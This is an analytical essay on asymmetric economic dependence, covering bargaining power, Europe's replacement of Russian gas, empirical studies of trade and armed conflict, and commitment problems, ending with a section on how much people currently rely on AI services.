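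Some strong positions also undermine themselves. A monopolist that charges a high price gives others a reason to start producing the same good or a substitute. The oil exporters' organisation OPEC is a good example. After its members raised prices in 1973, it became worthwhile to drill in the North Sea and Alaska, and OPEC's share of world oil production fell from about half to less than a third by 1985. (Part of the fall came from its members' own cuts in output, which they made to hold prices up.)

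Hirschman's other example was mining. Before a foreign firm builds a mine, it can take its money elsewhere, so the host government has to offer good terms. Suppose the mine would earn 60 a year after running costs, and the firm needs 45 to make the investment worthwhile, so the government can ask for at most 15. Once the firm has dug the shafts and laid a railway, it cannot take them away. If the government now demands 50, the firm still does better by staying and keeping 10 than by leaving with nothing.

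This is the hold-up problem again, except that here the foreign investor is the victim. A government that demands too much can deter firms considering the next mine. If nobody else knows how to run the mine or sell the ore, the firm keeps much of its bargaining power.

Hirschman's correction has limits. Dominant states sometimes pay close attention, as German business associations and research institutes did in south-eastern Europe between the wars. Dependent countries may pay little attention while trade is going well. Even those that badly want independence still need other trading partners.

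### Emerson's four ways to reduce an imbalance

The sociologist Emerson had already set out a dependent party's options more systematically in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He objected to calling people powerful without saying over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and held that it equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A controls and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. A's dependence on B works the same way, so two parties can each have great power over the other.

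Emerson illustrated the theory with an example about children. A and B are each other's only playmates, and they take turns choosing the game. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. Because A now has another playmate, Emerson expected A to gradually dominate B, even if none of the children understood why. Each child's dependence has two factors, so four changes could reduce the imbalance.

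B might want to play less, which reduces A's power but means B gives up something it used to enjoy. Emerson expected people to withdraw like this mainly when circumstances block the other options. A country can reduce its needs much less painfully. For example, households that insulate their roofs need less gas and stay just as warm.

B might also find other playmates. Lithuania did the equivalent in 2014. It had bought all its gas from the Russian state company Gazprom, and it leased a floating terminal to import liquefied natural gas by ship. Gazprom cut its price by about a fifth that May, months before the terminal opened. The terminal was probably not the only reason, since Gazprom also faced an EU competition case.

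Another option is to give A more reason to value the relationship. Emerson thought groups do this when they give status to their best members, who are also the most able to leave. In his made-up example, a group's dependence on its most valued member is 5 and that member's dependence on the group is 1. Offering prestige can raise the member's dependence to 5 as well, and the group gives up little by offering it. A small country that hosts a large ally's naval base may gain some protection in a similar way.

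Finally, B and C might agree to play with A only on terms they have settled together, which denies A the alternative that made it powerful. Emerson's example was workers forming unions. Oil-exporting countries did much the same when they founded OPEC in 1960, after large oil companies cut the prices used to calculate their payments to the exporters' governments. Emerson distinguished such a coalition from a friendship between B and C, which gives each of them another playmate but leaves A free to deal with them separately.

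These options have different effects in the bargaining model, where A's fallback was 40, B's was 10, and they divided 100 into 65 and 35. Suppose B builds up stocks to last through a dispute, which raises its fallback to 20. The split becomes 60 and 40. If the stocks cost 3 a year, B is still 2 better off, even if it never uses them. Suppose instead that B's fallback stays at 10, and A's is 40 only because A could turn to C. If C promises not to deal with A, and A's fallback drops to 10, each side gets 50. But C could then gain by breaking its promise, which is why such coalitions are hard to hold together.

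A dependent party can also adjust in a way that leaves it just as dependent. Emerson called this cost reduction, a change in values that makes complying less painful. The entrapment that Kirshner describes, in which officials come to want what the larger partner wants, looks like an example. The two sides may quarrel less afterwards, but the stronger party can still make new demands.

Emerson argued that an unbalanced relationship is unstable because the stronger side is tempted to use its power and the weaker side then reacts. He did not claim that theory alone could predict which reaction would follow, and he did not say how long it would take. For a country that needs fuel before winter, the timing may matter most.

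### Europe and Russian gas

From 2010 to 2021, Russia supplied between 35 and 45 per cent of the EU's gas, according to ACER (2026), the EU's agency for energy regulators. Most of it came through pipelines under long-term contracts. Many European politicians thought relying on Russian gas was safe because Russia needed the money. Russia also could not easily sell the same gas elsewhere, since the pipelines from its western Siberian fields led to Europe, not China. Sceptics pointed out that disputes between Russia and Ukraine had already interrupted deliveries in 2006 and 2009.

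Poland and Lithuania built LNG terminals after those disputes, but the EU as a whole did not become much less dependent. This counts against Hirschman's argument about attention, at least for the period when gas was cheap and kept flowing.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, experts disagreed about whether Europe could cope without Russian energy. In March, the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated that a complete stop to Russian energy imports would shrink the German economy by 0.5 to 3 per cent. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemicals company BASF, warned that it could cause Germany's worst crisis since the Second World War.

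Russia began reducing supplies before the invasion. ACER traces the breakdown to the summer of 2021, when Russia stopped direct spot sales (gas sold for prompt delivery outside the long-term contracts). Gazprom was also slow to refill large storage sites in the EU before the winter. In spring 2022 Russia demanded payment in roubles, and in April it cut off Poland and Bulgaria, which had refused. From June it reduced the flow through Nord Stream, its main pipeline to Germany, and by early September the flow had stopped. Explosions wrecked most of the pipeline later that month. Deliveries through Ukraine ended in January 2025, when the transit agreement expired.

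Bulgaria had bought about 90 per cent of its gas from Russia, so its refusal supports Hirschman's point that trade figures are a poor guide to determination. Its break with Russia may be incomplete, though. ACER mentions reports that people in Bulgaria still use Russian gas, either bought through Greece or taken from a pipeline that crosses the country.

Europe replaced most of its Russian gas within two years. By September 2023 Russian pipeline gas had fallen to around 8 per cent of EU supply, with Russian LNG providing another 5 or 6 per cent. According to the Council of the EU's *Where does the EU's gas come from?*, imports from Russia fell from over 150 billion cubic metres in 2021 to 36 billion in 2025. The United States and Norway together supplied about 67 billion more than before, which made up for more than half of the drop. EU demand also fell by over 19 per cent between 2021 and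 2024, partly because of better insulation and mild winters and partly because factories cut production. Europe therefore reduced its dependence mainly through Emerson's first two options, wanting less and finding other sources.

This was expensive. The benchmark European gas price rose from about €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to more than €300 when it peaked in August 2022. According to the think tank Bruegel, EU governments set aside more than €600 billion to protect households and firms from high energy prices. That figure overstates the loss, since much of the money went from European taxpayers to European consumers, but Europe also had to pay foreign suppliers far more. Even so, the German economy grew in 2022 and shrank by less than 1 per cent in 2023, so Bachmann and his colleagues were much more accurate than Brudermüller.

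Russia did not get the large political concession it presumably wanted. European governments kept arming Ukraine and added sanctions. But their dependence restrained them. They banned Russian coal and most Russian oil in 2022 while leaving gas imports legal for years, and many European companies accepted a version of the rouble payments. Gazprom did well at first because high prices made up for lost sales, but in 2023 it reported a loss of 629 billion roubles, its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

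In Keohane and Nye's terms, Europe was extremely sensitive to a gas cut-off but less vulnerable than it seemed, while Gazprom was more vulnerable than it seemed. A state in Russia's position has to win concessions before its customers find other suppliers.

### The ban on the remaining gas

In January 2026 the EU adopted a law that will end all Russian gas imports. It has prohibited imports under new contracts since 18 March. Under existing long-term contracts, LNG imports must stop on 1 January 2027 and pipeline imports on 30 September 2027. The pipeline deadline can move to 1 November at the latest if a country risks missing its storage target. High North News reports that a qualified majority adopted the law over the objections of Hungary and Slovakia, while Bulgaria abstained.

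Meanwhile, ACER found that the EU imported 7 per cent more Russian pipeline gas and 11 per cent more Russian LNG from January to May 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Buyers were probably stocking up before the deadlines, and they also needed gas from any available source after the Strait of Hormuz closed. *EU Payments for Russian LNG Near €50 Billion as Import Ban Approaches* (Humpert, 2026) reports an estimate by the campaign group Urgewald that the EU spent €10.3 billion between January and November on gas from Yamal LNG, a plant in the Russian Arctic. It had spent €7.2 billion in the whole of 2025. The volume rose by only 6.3 per cent, so most of the increase came from higher prices.

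The Yamal plant now seems to depend on Europe more than Europe depends on it. All Russian LNG covers 5 or 6 per cent of EU gas consumption, whereas about four fifths of Yamal's shipments between January and October went to the EU. The plant has only 14 specialised tankers that can sail through thick ice, and gCaptain puts the average voyage to Europe at 8.3 days. If a voyage to Asia takes three times as long, each tanker can deliver only about a third as many cargoes. The ban also begins in winter, when ice makes the eastern route hardest.

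On 4 March, according to Offshore Energy, President Putin suggested that Russia could stop supplying Europe before Europe stopped buying, and sell the gas elsewhere. Every Yamal cargo had gone to the EU in February, so this was hard to believe. Deliveries continued, and in November the chairman of Novatek, the company behind the Yamal plant, said it would supply Europe "right up until 11:30 p.m. on December 31". Novatek has arranged sales to Turkey and Vietnam and plans to send more to China, so the ban may hurt it less than these figures suggest.

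Vested interests have already weakened some of the European measures. The EU had planned to ban European companies from trading Russian gas anywhere in the world, starting in 2027. Greece feared this would harm its shipping companies, and Ulvin (2026), in *EU ville forby handel av russisk gass*, reports that several companies may now continue. Kirk (2026), in *The EU’s Russian Gas Ban Is Coming*, says the exemption covers some shipments to buyers outside the EU under pre-war contracts. Slovakia has gone to court to overturn the wider ban.

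Europe has also become more dependent on the United States. According to the Norwegian research institute NUPI, the American share of LNG imports into the European Economic Area rose from 57 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 62 per cent in the first half of 2026. The Russian share rose from 16 to 19 per cent, and the share of all other suppliers fell from 27 to 19 per cent. Brussels Signal's *EU imports record amount of Russian LNG as foreign dependence grows* (2026) reports that American LNG is also, on average, the most expensive option for European buyers.

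This new dependence differs from the old one because ships can bring gas from anywhere, and the terminals Europe built for American LNG can also receive gas from Qatar or Nigeria. But that helps only if other sellers have gas to spare. While the Strait of Hormuz is closed, Qatar cannot replace American supplies, and a US government threat to limit exports would be much more serious than in a year of plentiful gas.

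### What an escape requires

Europe had time to adjust because Russia reduced its deliveries in stages. The largest cuts came in summer, when people burn little gas for heating, and governments used those months to fill storage. A complete cutoff in January 2022 would have been much harder to manage. China's rare-earth controls in 2025 left carmakers only weeks to adjust.

Europe also needed other countries to have gas to sell. American export plants were already operating, and Chinese demand for LNG fell in 2022, which freed cargoes for Europe. Germany had no LNG terminal of its own when Russia invaded, but it could import through its neighbours, and it opened a floating terminal that December.

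Hungary and Slovakia say they lack such alternatives. Both got at least 70 per cent of their gas from Russia in 2024. The Barents Observer quotes Slovakia's argument that bottlenecks outside its territory limit its access to other gas at a reasonable cost, and Hungary points out that it has no coast. ACER's evidence only partly supports them. ACER finds that LNG terminals in the wider region have far more unused and planned capacity than is needed to replace Russian pipeline gas, and Romania's new Black Sea field should add 8 to 10 billion cubic metres a year. But ACER warns that the terminals are useful only if buyers can use them and pipelines can carry the gas inland. Hungary and Slovakia can probably manage without Russian gas, though they may have to pay more to replace it than coastal countries do.

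Europe could outbid poorer countries for scarce LNG. In July 2022, during a summer of long power cuts, Pakistan tried to buy ten cargoes and received no offers. So when one region reduces its dependence, it can use up spare supplies that another needs. Rich countries also have to keep paying for alternatives after the danger seems over, because a dominant supplier can lower its prices until new competitors fail. The EU's energy commissioner has ruled out a return to Russian energy regardless of peace talks, according to Euronews' *EU won't return to Russian energy regardless of peace talks* (2026). If investors believe this, they have less reason to fear that cheap Russian gas will ruin them.

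Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, ran its economy on Russian gas that it hardly paid for. Its leaders had known for months that the agreement allowing transit through Ukraine might lapse, but they had neither the money to replace the gas nor an alternative supplier. When deliveries stopped on 1 January 2025, homes lost heating and hot water, and nearly all factories except food producers shut down.

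A dependent party also needs people with the skills to replace what the other side supplies. Germany could burn more coal in 2022 because it had kept old power stations in reserve and could still find people to run them. If it had lost both the stations and the skills, money could not have restored that electricity by winter. Western countries face this problem with rare earths, because they let most of their refining industry close and now have to train specialists as well as build plants. The same could happen to people who hand their work over to AI and stop practising it. Skills are also easy to neglect, because a government can measure how much gas it has in storage but may not discover that it lacks experienced engineers until it tries to restart a plant.

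## Whether unequal dependence leads to armed conflict

Bulgaria became Germany's ally, and Europe found other gas suppliers. A dependent country that will not give way and cannot find another partner might fight instead.

The stronger side might also start a war, since it has little of the fear of loss that the commercial peace thesis relies on. But it has no need to fight if its partner gives way. Unequal dependence could therefore make war either more or less likely.

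In a militarised dispute, at least one government threatens, displays or uses military force. Few of these disputes are wars. For example, the standard data set counted the Peruvian navy's seizure of American fishing boats, in waters that Peru claimed, as a use of force. Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, points out that the number of militarised disputes has not fallen since the Second World War, although countries now trade and invest much more with each other. But the number of countries has roughly tripled, so many more pairs could have disputes. Because totals can't settle whether dependence leads to conflict, most researchers compare pairs of countries year by year and record whether each pair had a militarised dispute.

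### How much the less dependent side would lose

Russett, Oneal and Davis (1998), in *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, measured a country's dependence on a partner by dividing its trade with that partner by its national income. For each pair of countries, they used only the lower score. They reasoned that either government can start a fight, so the less dependent one determines how restrained the pair is. Their 19,752 observations covered 1950 to 1985 and included only neighbours and pairs with a major power. Disputes were less common when the less dependent country's score was higher, but the estimate was rather uncertain. If trade had no effect, chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 9 per cent of the time.

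Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, found clearer results for a longer period, 1885 to 1992, using nearly 10,000 pairs of states. They looked at disputes in which at least one soldier died, and controlled for each pair's trade and fatal disputes over the previous seven years. For two minor powers that shared a border, had no alliance and traded little, they estimated a 0.86 per cent chance of a fatal dispute in any year. Raising the less dependent country's trade dependence from the 10th to the 90th percentile among neighbours cut this estimate by about a third, to 0.58 per cent. In a book from the same year, they reported that militarised disputes of any kind were 43 per cent less likely than in a typical pair if both countries depended on their trade with each other.

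These results suggest that trade promotes peace when both sides have a lot to lose, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of inequality itself. Suppose two countries have national incomes of 1,000 and 50, and trade worth 10 passes between them. The trade equals 1 per cent of the larger country's income and 20 per cent of the smaller one's. In a second pair with the same amount of trade, both countries have incomes of 1,000, so the trade equals 1 per cent of each. The analysis gives both pairs a score of 1, the lower of the two percentages, so it would not detect whether the smaller country's heavy dependence made it more submissive or more desperate.

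Peace might also encourage trade, since firms avoid places where they expect fighting. The same book found that a dispute reduced trade between the two states by only 8 per cent, which suggests the effect of peace on trade is not the whole explanation. But trade may already have been low for years before the dispute if firms had long expected trouble.

### Why different measures give different answers

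According to *Economic Interdependence* (Barbieri, 1996), extensive economic ties made militarised disputes more likely between 1870 and 1938. The study covers 14,341 observations of pairs of countries, with 270 disputes and 14 wars, and controls for shared borders, democracy, alliances and relative power.

Barbieri measured dependence by a partner's share of a country's total trade, and directly tested the effect of equal dependence. The importance of a relationship is the square root of the product of the two countries' shares. Its symmetry is 1 minus the difference between the shares. Germany made up about 55 per cent of Bulgaria's trade in 1938 and Bulgaria about 1.3 per cent of Germany's, so the relationship scores about 0.08 for importance and 0.46 for symmetry. Two countries that each did 8 per cent of their trade with the other would have the same importance score but a symmetry of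 1. The symmetry score means little by itself, because two countries that hardly traded at all would also score almost 1.

Barbieri found that trade was most likely to accompany peace when the partners depended on each other about equally. Even then, low to moderate dependence reduced disputes, while very close ties increased them. Extreme dependence was the most dangerous, whether equal or not. These findings give some support to the idea that equality helps, but they do not show that inequality is the main danger. Barbieri found no effect on wars, but the study included only 14 and could easily have missed an effect.

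The two ways of measuring dependence can rank countries in opposite orders. Hegre (2005), in *Identifying How Trade Matters in Empirical Studies of Interstate Conflict*, discusses a formula by the political scientists Gartzke and Li that connects them:

trade with partner ÷ national income = (trade with partner ÷ total trade) × (total trade ÷ national income)

Suppose a country's total trade equals 10 per cent of its income, and it does 60 per cent of that trade with one neighbour. A second country's total trade equals its whole income, and it does 15 per cent of that trade with one neighbour. Barbieri's method measures dependence as a share of total trade, so the first country counts as four times as dependent on its neighbour as the second. Oneal and Russett's method measures it as a share of income, so the second country counts as more dependent, at 15 per cent compared with 6.

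Gartzke and Li argued that this helps to explain why the studies disagree, because a high trade share may mean that a country trades little with the world. Hegre considers their formula very useful but thinks some of their conclusions hold only under very restrictive assumptions. The period studied cannot fully explain the disagreement, since Oneal and Russett later used data beginning in 1885. The choice of countries may also matter. Oneal and Russett replied to such challenges in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (1999), concluding from data for 1950 to 1992 that trade still reduced conflict. They found that trade was associated with more conflict only among pairs of countries that were not neighbours and did not include a major power. Such countries rarely have much reason to fight, or the means to do so.

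Researchers using Oneal and Russett's measure may also credit trade with an effect that comes from differences in country size. Suppose two countries have incomes of 500 each and trade 10 with each other, so each scores 2 per cent. If their incomes were 900 and 100 instead, the lower of their two scores would be 1.1 per cent, although the trade was the same. The country that depends less on the trade is usually also the larger one, and often the stronger one militarily.

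In the model in Hegre's *Trade, Size Asymmetry, and Militarized Conflict* (2001), trade most reduces the incentive to fight when the two countries are fairly similar in size, and data from 1950 to 1992 largely support this. Trade between countries of unequal size may therefore do less for peace, but this does not show that it leads to war.

Size can also make trade and conflict appear related when neither affects the other. Large countries close to each other trade more and also have more disputes. Hegre (2009), in *Trade Dependence or Size Dependence?*, warns that studies that don't account for this may misjudge the effect of trade. Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010), in *Trade Does Promote Peace*, corrected earlier analyses, one of which had not properly accounted for size or power, and again found that more trade went with less conflict. Their estimates also accounted for the possibility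 that conflict reduces trade. Trade probably reduces conflict somewhat when losing it would hurt both sides, but the effect of unequal dependence is much less certain.

### Minor disputes and military force

Dependence might encourage minor disputes while preventing serious ones. In Crescenzi's model, a country that would be hurt too badly by cutting ties faces demands, but it gives in before either side uses force. Researchers would therefore conclude that dependence causes conflict if they counted every dispute, but that it prevents it if they counted only fighting.

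Crescenzi tested this on seven rich democracies between 1966 and 1992. Each country could be the target of demands from any of the others, and the final sample contained 40 such pairings. To estimate what a country would lose if trade with a partner broke off, Crescenzi multiplied that partner's share of the country's trade by a score for how little the country's imports from the partner responded to price. When the target had more to lose, the other country was more likely to use non-military pressure, such as demands and sanctions, and less likely to threaten, display or use force. The other country's own potential loss had no clear effect on either.

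This fits the model, but the evidence is weak. Crescenzi recorded only the most serious event in each relationship over 27 years, so a relationship that had once involved a show of force would probably not count as having low-level conflict. The two findings may therefore be largely the same. None of the seven countries fought a war with another.

The estimates also suggest that how easily a country could replace its imports mattered more than how much it traded. When a partner accounts for 10 per cent of the target's trade, the estimated chance of a threat or use of force at some point in the period falls from about 96 per cent if the imports are easy to replace to about 42 per cent if they are hard to replace. Even the lower figure seems very high for rich democracies, and 40 cases are too few to estimate such chances precisely. More trade was associated with more high-level conflict unless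 the imports were hard to replace, which is further reason to doubt studies that use trade volume to measure dependence.

Gartzke and Jo found that pairs of liberal states had fewer militarised disputes but more disputes without force. This also fits the idea that governments with close ties quarrel by means other than force, although the study concerns liberal states in general rather than unequal dependence.

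### Whether a rival would simply demand more

*Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) argues that a government with more to lose from war is not necessarily less likely to fight, because its rival will notice how much it has to lose and ask for more.

In their example, states A and B are quarrelling over $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost A $20, so A expects to get $30 from a war. A does not know how much B would lose by fighting. The loss could be anything from $0 to $40, and B has reason to claim that it is very small. A offers B $30, which is just enough for B to accept if its loss would be average. If its loss would be lower than that, B fights, so the chance of war is one half.

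Suppose A and B also trade if they stay at peace, and the trade is worth 10 to each. If A still offered 30, B would fight only if its losses from war were below 10, and the chance of war would drop to a quarter. But A knows that B values the trade, so it offers only 20. B then accepts in the same cases as before, and the chance of war returns to a half. Trade has given A better terms without making peace more likely.

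The objection is right about the danger to B, but it goes too far in assuming that A always offers what B would just accept if B's losses were average. A would lose its own share of the trade in a war, so it has reason to be more careful. If A picks the offer with the best average result for itself, it offers 40 with or without trade. B refuses that offer a quarter of the time without trade but always accepts it with trade. The economist Solomon Polachek and the political scientist Jun Xiang later reached the same general conclusion, that the prospect of losing trade makes war less likely in this kind of bargaining.

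The example also separates the total value of the trade from how unequally it benefits the two sides. Suppose the trade is worth 20 to B and nothing to A. A's best offer is now 30 instead of 40, and B still always accepts. The inequality shifts 10 of the disputed money from B to A without bringing back the danger of war. If real bargaining works similarly, researchers may find little effect of inequality on conflict because the weaker side makes concessions.

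This result requires A to know how much B depends on the trade. If A believes the trade is worth 20 to B, but it is really worth only 5, A offers 30 and B refuses whenever its losses from war are below 15. The chance of war is then 37.5 per cent, which is higher than with no trade. An unequal relationship may be most dangerous when the stronger side overestimates its leverage, which is easy to do because trade statistics are a poor guide to dependence.

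### Using trade to show resolve

Gartzke and colleagues think economic ties promote peace mainly by giving governments a way to show that they are serious without fighting, though they accept that fear of losing trade may prevent minor quarrels. A government that gives up valuable trade over a dispute is easier to believe than one that only says it is willing to go to war, because a government that was bluffing would rather keep the trade. Its opponent can then make a better offer, and both avoid a war that would have started from a misjudgement.

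Stopping trade signals a willingness to fight only if the trade is valuable to the side that stops it. If B could get an offer that was 25 better by giving up trade worth 10, it would gain by doing so even if it had no intention of fighting. In an unequal relationship, the less dependent side can do great harm by stopping trade, but it gives up so little that it reveals little about its willingness to fight. The dependent side would send a much clearer signal, but it might ruin itself.

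Their example of a crisis that ended this way dates from 1911, when France sent troops to the Moroccan capital, Fez, and Germany demanded compensation. Talks broke down in July, and war seemed close. France and Britain began withdrawing money from German banks, which caused a financial crisis in September and threatened the German currency's link to gold. In November, Germany recognised Morocco as a French protectorate. By withdrawing the money, France and Britain also put at risk the international gold standard, which all three countries valued.

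Their other example looks more like ordinary leverage. In 1956, Britain and France attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. The United States began selling pounds on 5 November and threatened to block Britain's access to money from the International Monetary Fund. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day. Selling pounds showed that Britain needed American financial support far more than the United States needed British goodwill, and this unequal dependence helped to stop the war. The sales did not show that the United States would fight Britain, which hardly anyone expected.

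Gartzke and colleagues also studied pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power, from 1951 to 1985. They estimated that two average neighbours without an alliance had about a 1.05 per cent chance of starting a militarised dispute in a given year. The chance was 0.28 per cent if both states were one standard deviation higher in openness to foreign capital and in foreign investment. Trade had no clear effect in their larger samples, but it reduced disputes in the smaller samples with investment data.

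They found more disputes between pairs of countries in which one fixed its exchange rate to the other's currency. Such a peg creates unequal dependence, because the country that adopts it largely has to follow the other's monetary policy. In the analysis with all the economic measures, the estimates imply that a peg raises the yearly chance of a dispute between average neighbours from about 1 to nearly 4 per cent. But this analysis has only 2,133 observations, and the effect was not statistically significant in one of the larger samples. Many of the pegs also date from colonial rule, so old resentments might explain both the pegs and the disputes.

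The researchers argued that fear of losing trade and investment should have no effect on conflict, so they took their results as support for signalling. But if A also considers its own losses, both explanations predict that closer ties go with fewer disputes, so these data cannot be used to choose between them. Oneal and Russett report that countries with close ties have fewer minor military disputes as well as fewer fatal ones. If signalling is the reason, most of it must happen without even a threat of force.

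### Fear of losing trade in the future

The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in 1996 that a government's decision whether to fight depends more on the trade it expects in later years than on how much it trades now. A dependent state that expects trade to continue has good reason to keep the peace. If it expects its partner to cut it off, it may go to war to secure the supplies or markets it would lose.

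Suppose that B gets 35 a year while it trades with A and 10 a year without the trade. Over ten years, B would get 350 if the trade continued, but only 125 if A stopped trading after the first year (35 plus nine years at 10). A war that would bring B 200 on average is a bad choice if B expects the trade to continue and a tempting one if it expects a cut-off, although B's trade this year is the same either way. A less dependent B that could get 30 a year without the trade would have little reason to fight even if it expected a cut-off, because it would still get 305 over the ten years.

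Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 is one of the best examples of unequal dependence leading to armed conflict. Japan bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States, which could do without Japanese trade fairly easily. After Japan moved troops into southern Indochina that July, the United States froze Japanese assets, which in practice ended the oil sales. Japan had enough oil in stock for two years at most, and its navy would weaken as the stocks ran down. In December, rather than give in, Japan attacked the United States, a much stronger opponent, and set out to capture the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

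But Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the United States imposed the embargo because of Japanese expansion. The fear of losing oil may explain the timing of Japan's attack better than it explains why the two countries were enemies. Copeland later examined some 40 conflicts involving major powers between 1790 and 1991. Such cases can show how fear about future trade contributed to a conflict, but they are less useful for judging how often governments had the same fear and stayed at peace.

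Expectations are hard to measure across thousands of pairs of countries. Russett and colleagues included the change in trade over the previous three years, and found that disputes were more common when trade had been losing importance. This result was clearer than the one for the level of trade, since chance alone would produce a link this strong only about 3 per cent of the time. The finding fits Copeland's argument, but past trade is a rough guide to what a government expects. Firms may also have cut back trade because they saw a dispute coming.

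If Copeland is right, a stronger state that uses its leverage too often can make war more likely, as well as driving its partners to other suppliers. The risk is greater when a partner expects to be cut off and has no other supplier. Japan, for example, had few possible suppliers that were not allied with the United States or under its influence.

### When one side will be weaker later

A country may also fear that trade will continue on ever worse terms. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explain how this fear can lead to war through a commitment problem, even between governments that know each other's strength and intentions. The side that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, because nothing will force it to do so once it is stronger.

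Suppose an agreement between A and B yields 100 a year for ten years. If B leaves now, it gets 28 a year and A gets 40. If B stays, its own industry closes during the first year, and from the second year B gets only 15 a year. (This is B's share in the bargaining model when its fallback is worth nothing and A has three quarters of the bargaining weight.) To keep B in the agreement, A can offer at most the whole 100 in the first year.

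| What happens | B's total over ten years | A's total over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| B leaves now | 280 | 400 |
| B stays, gets 100 in the first year and 15 a year afterwards | 235 | 765 |
| B stays and gets 30 every year | 300 | 700 |

Both would be better off if B stayed and got 30 every year than if it left. But from the second year A could cut B's share to 15, and B would have nowhere else to go. So B leaves, and together they lose 320. Neither side has misunderstood anything. B would leave even if A sincerely meant to treat it well, unless B had reason to believe that A would still mean it in year two.

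Small changes would solve the problem. If a court or an alliance could guarantee B just over 20 in each year after the first, B could do better by staying. B could also do better by staying if its industry took two years to close instead of one, because A could then offer up to 100 in each of those years, and B could get as much as 320. A might also be able to borrow against its later gains and pay B more than 45 extra at the start. Powell stresses that the problem arises only when the change in power is large and fast compared with what the stronger side can offer in advance.

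B could also keep its industry alive, though this would waste 10 a year. The two would then have 90 to divide, and B would leave if A pushed its share below 28. With 30 for B and 60 for A, both would be better off than if B left. In this example, subsidizing an industry that could not compete with imports makes continued trade safe for B, even though the subsidy may look like a step away from trade.

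B can leave peacefully, but its departure becomes a war if A is willing to use force to stop it. Suppose B would lose 20 by fighting. If it were sure to win, it would end up with 260, more than the 235 it could get by staying. If it had a one in ten chance of losing the war and everything else, it would expect only 232 and would stay. So a state that sees its position getting worse may still accept the decline if it has little hope of winning.

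Unequal dependence may not lead to war more often because the dependent side is frequently also militarily weaker. In Oneal and Russett's study, fatal disputes were 71 per cent less likely in pairs where one country had about 50 times the other's military capability than in pairs that were nearly equal. The dangerous cases are those in which the dependent side can still fight effectively but expects to lose that ability, as Japan did when its oil stocks were running down. An American promise to resume oil sales would not have solved Japan's problem, because the United States could have stopped them again later. Goldstein applies this commitment problem to people and AI, and it could give people a reason to halt AI before it became independent of them.

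Statistics on trade and war are poorly suited to detecting commitment problems. A country that expects to be exploited may never let trade grow, or may end it early. It then appears in the data as having little trade and no war, even though it gave up large gains because it could not trust its partner's future behaviour.

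## How much people rely on AI and how much AI relies on people

A country that fears exploitation may limit its trade with a stronger partner, but people have shown little of this caution with AI. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Like the volume of trade, this figure is a poor guide to dependence, because it doesn't measure what would be lost without AI. Suppose 1,000 office workers at one company use AI to tidy up their emails, which saves each of them ten minutes a day. Without it, the company would lose about 167 hours of work a day. At another company, nobody uses a chatbot, but a single AI system takes every customer's order. Without it, that company would lose its sales until it hired people to answer the phones.

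The US Defense Department has both kinds of use. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. According to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the platform, about half a million of them nearly every day. (A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than this total, so officials may be counting in different ways.)

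The platform helps with back-office work, among other tasks, and much of that work could probably wait. Harper also reported that more than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and helps officers choose targets. Maven has far fewer users than the platform, but losing it during a war could matter much more.

AI now does much of the work in software. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote roughly 30 per cent of the new Python functions that American programmers published on GitHub, a site for sharing code, at the end of 2024. By late 2026 it was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. The share for the whole software industry is less certain. Even a high share would not measure how much people would lose in an AI outage, because finished code keeps running without the AI that wrote it.

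### What people lose when AI stops working

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 service incidents at 30 AI providers during 2025 and 2026 and compared them with the records of traders on the Ethereum blockchain, whose programs profit from small price differences or from the order in which transactions go through. When Anthropic or OpenAI had an eight-hour disruption, the number of traders releasing a new program fell by about a third that day. It was again down by about a third two days later, and rebounded on the third day.

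Most programs that were already running kept trading at their usual rate during outages. The exception was forced sales of borrowers' collateral, which were less common for reasons Wu could not establish. These traders seem to need AI to build their software but not to run it. A cloud model takes seconds to answer, which is too slow for a program that must decide in milliseconds. By contrast, an outage would directly disrupt a company whose chatbot deals with customers.

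The blockchain does not record which AI service a trader used, or whether they switched to another during an outage. Losing every service at once might therefore delay much more work.

Italy had a longer interruption in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for four weeks after an order from the data protection authority. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) compared open-source developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced the Italians' coding activity by 6.4 per cent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. Coding activity fell most among less experienced developers.

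Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the same ban and found no overall change in output, though they found that less experienced developers produced more and better code without ChatGPT. But they compared only the four days before the ban with the four days after it, which may be too short a period to detect a slowdown in a project. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that some of their 36,000 developers may never have used ChatGPT and others may have evaded the ban.

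The longer study's average also includes non-users, so it understates the fall among users. If a quarter of the Italian developers had been using ChatGPT, an average fall of 6.4 per cent would mean a fall of about 26 per cent among users. ChatGPT was then four months old and much weaker than today's models, so neither study is much evidence of what developers would lose now.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days. The participants put off or abandoned some tasks and accepted lower standards in their writing. One student would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due, and said of coding without ChatGPT, "I don't think I can do it at all without it." But participants also reported understanding their work better and feeling that it was more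 their own, and some found other people more helpful than a chatbot.

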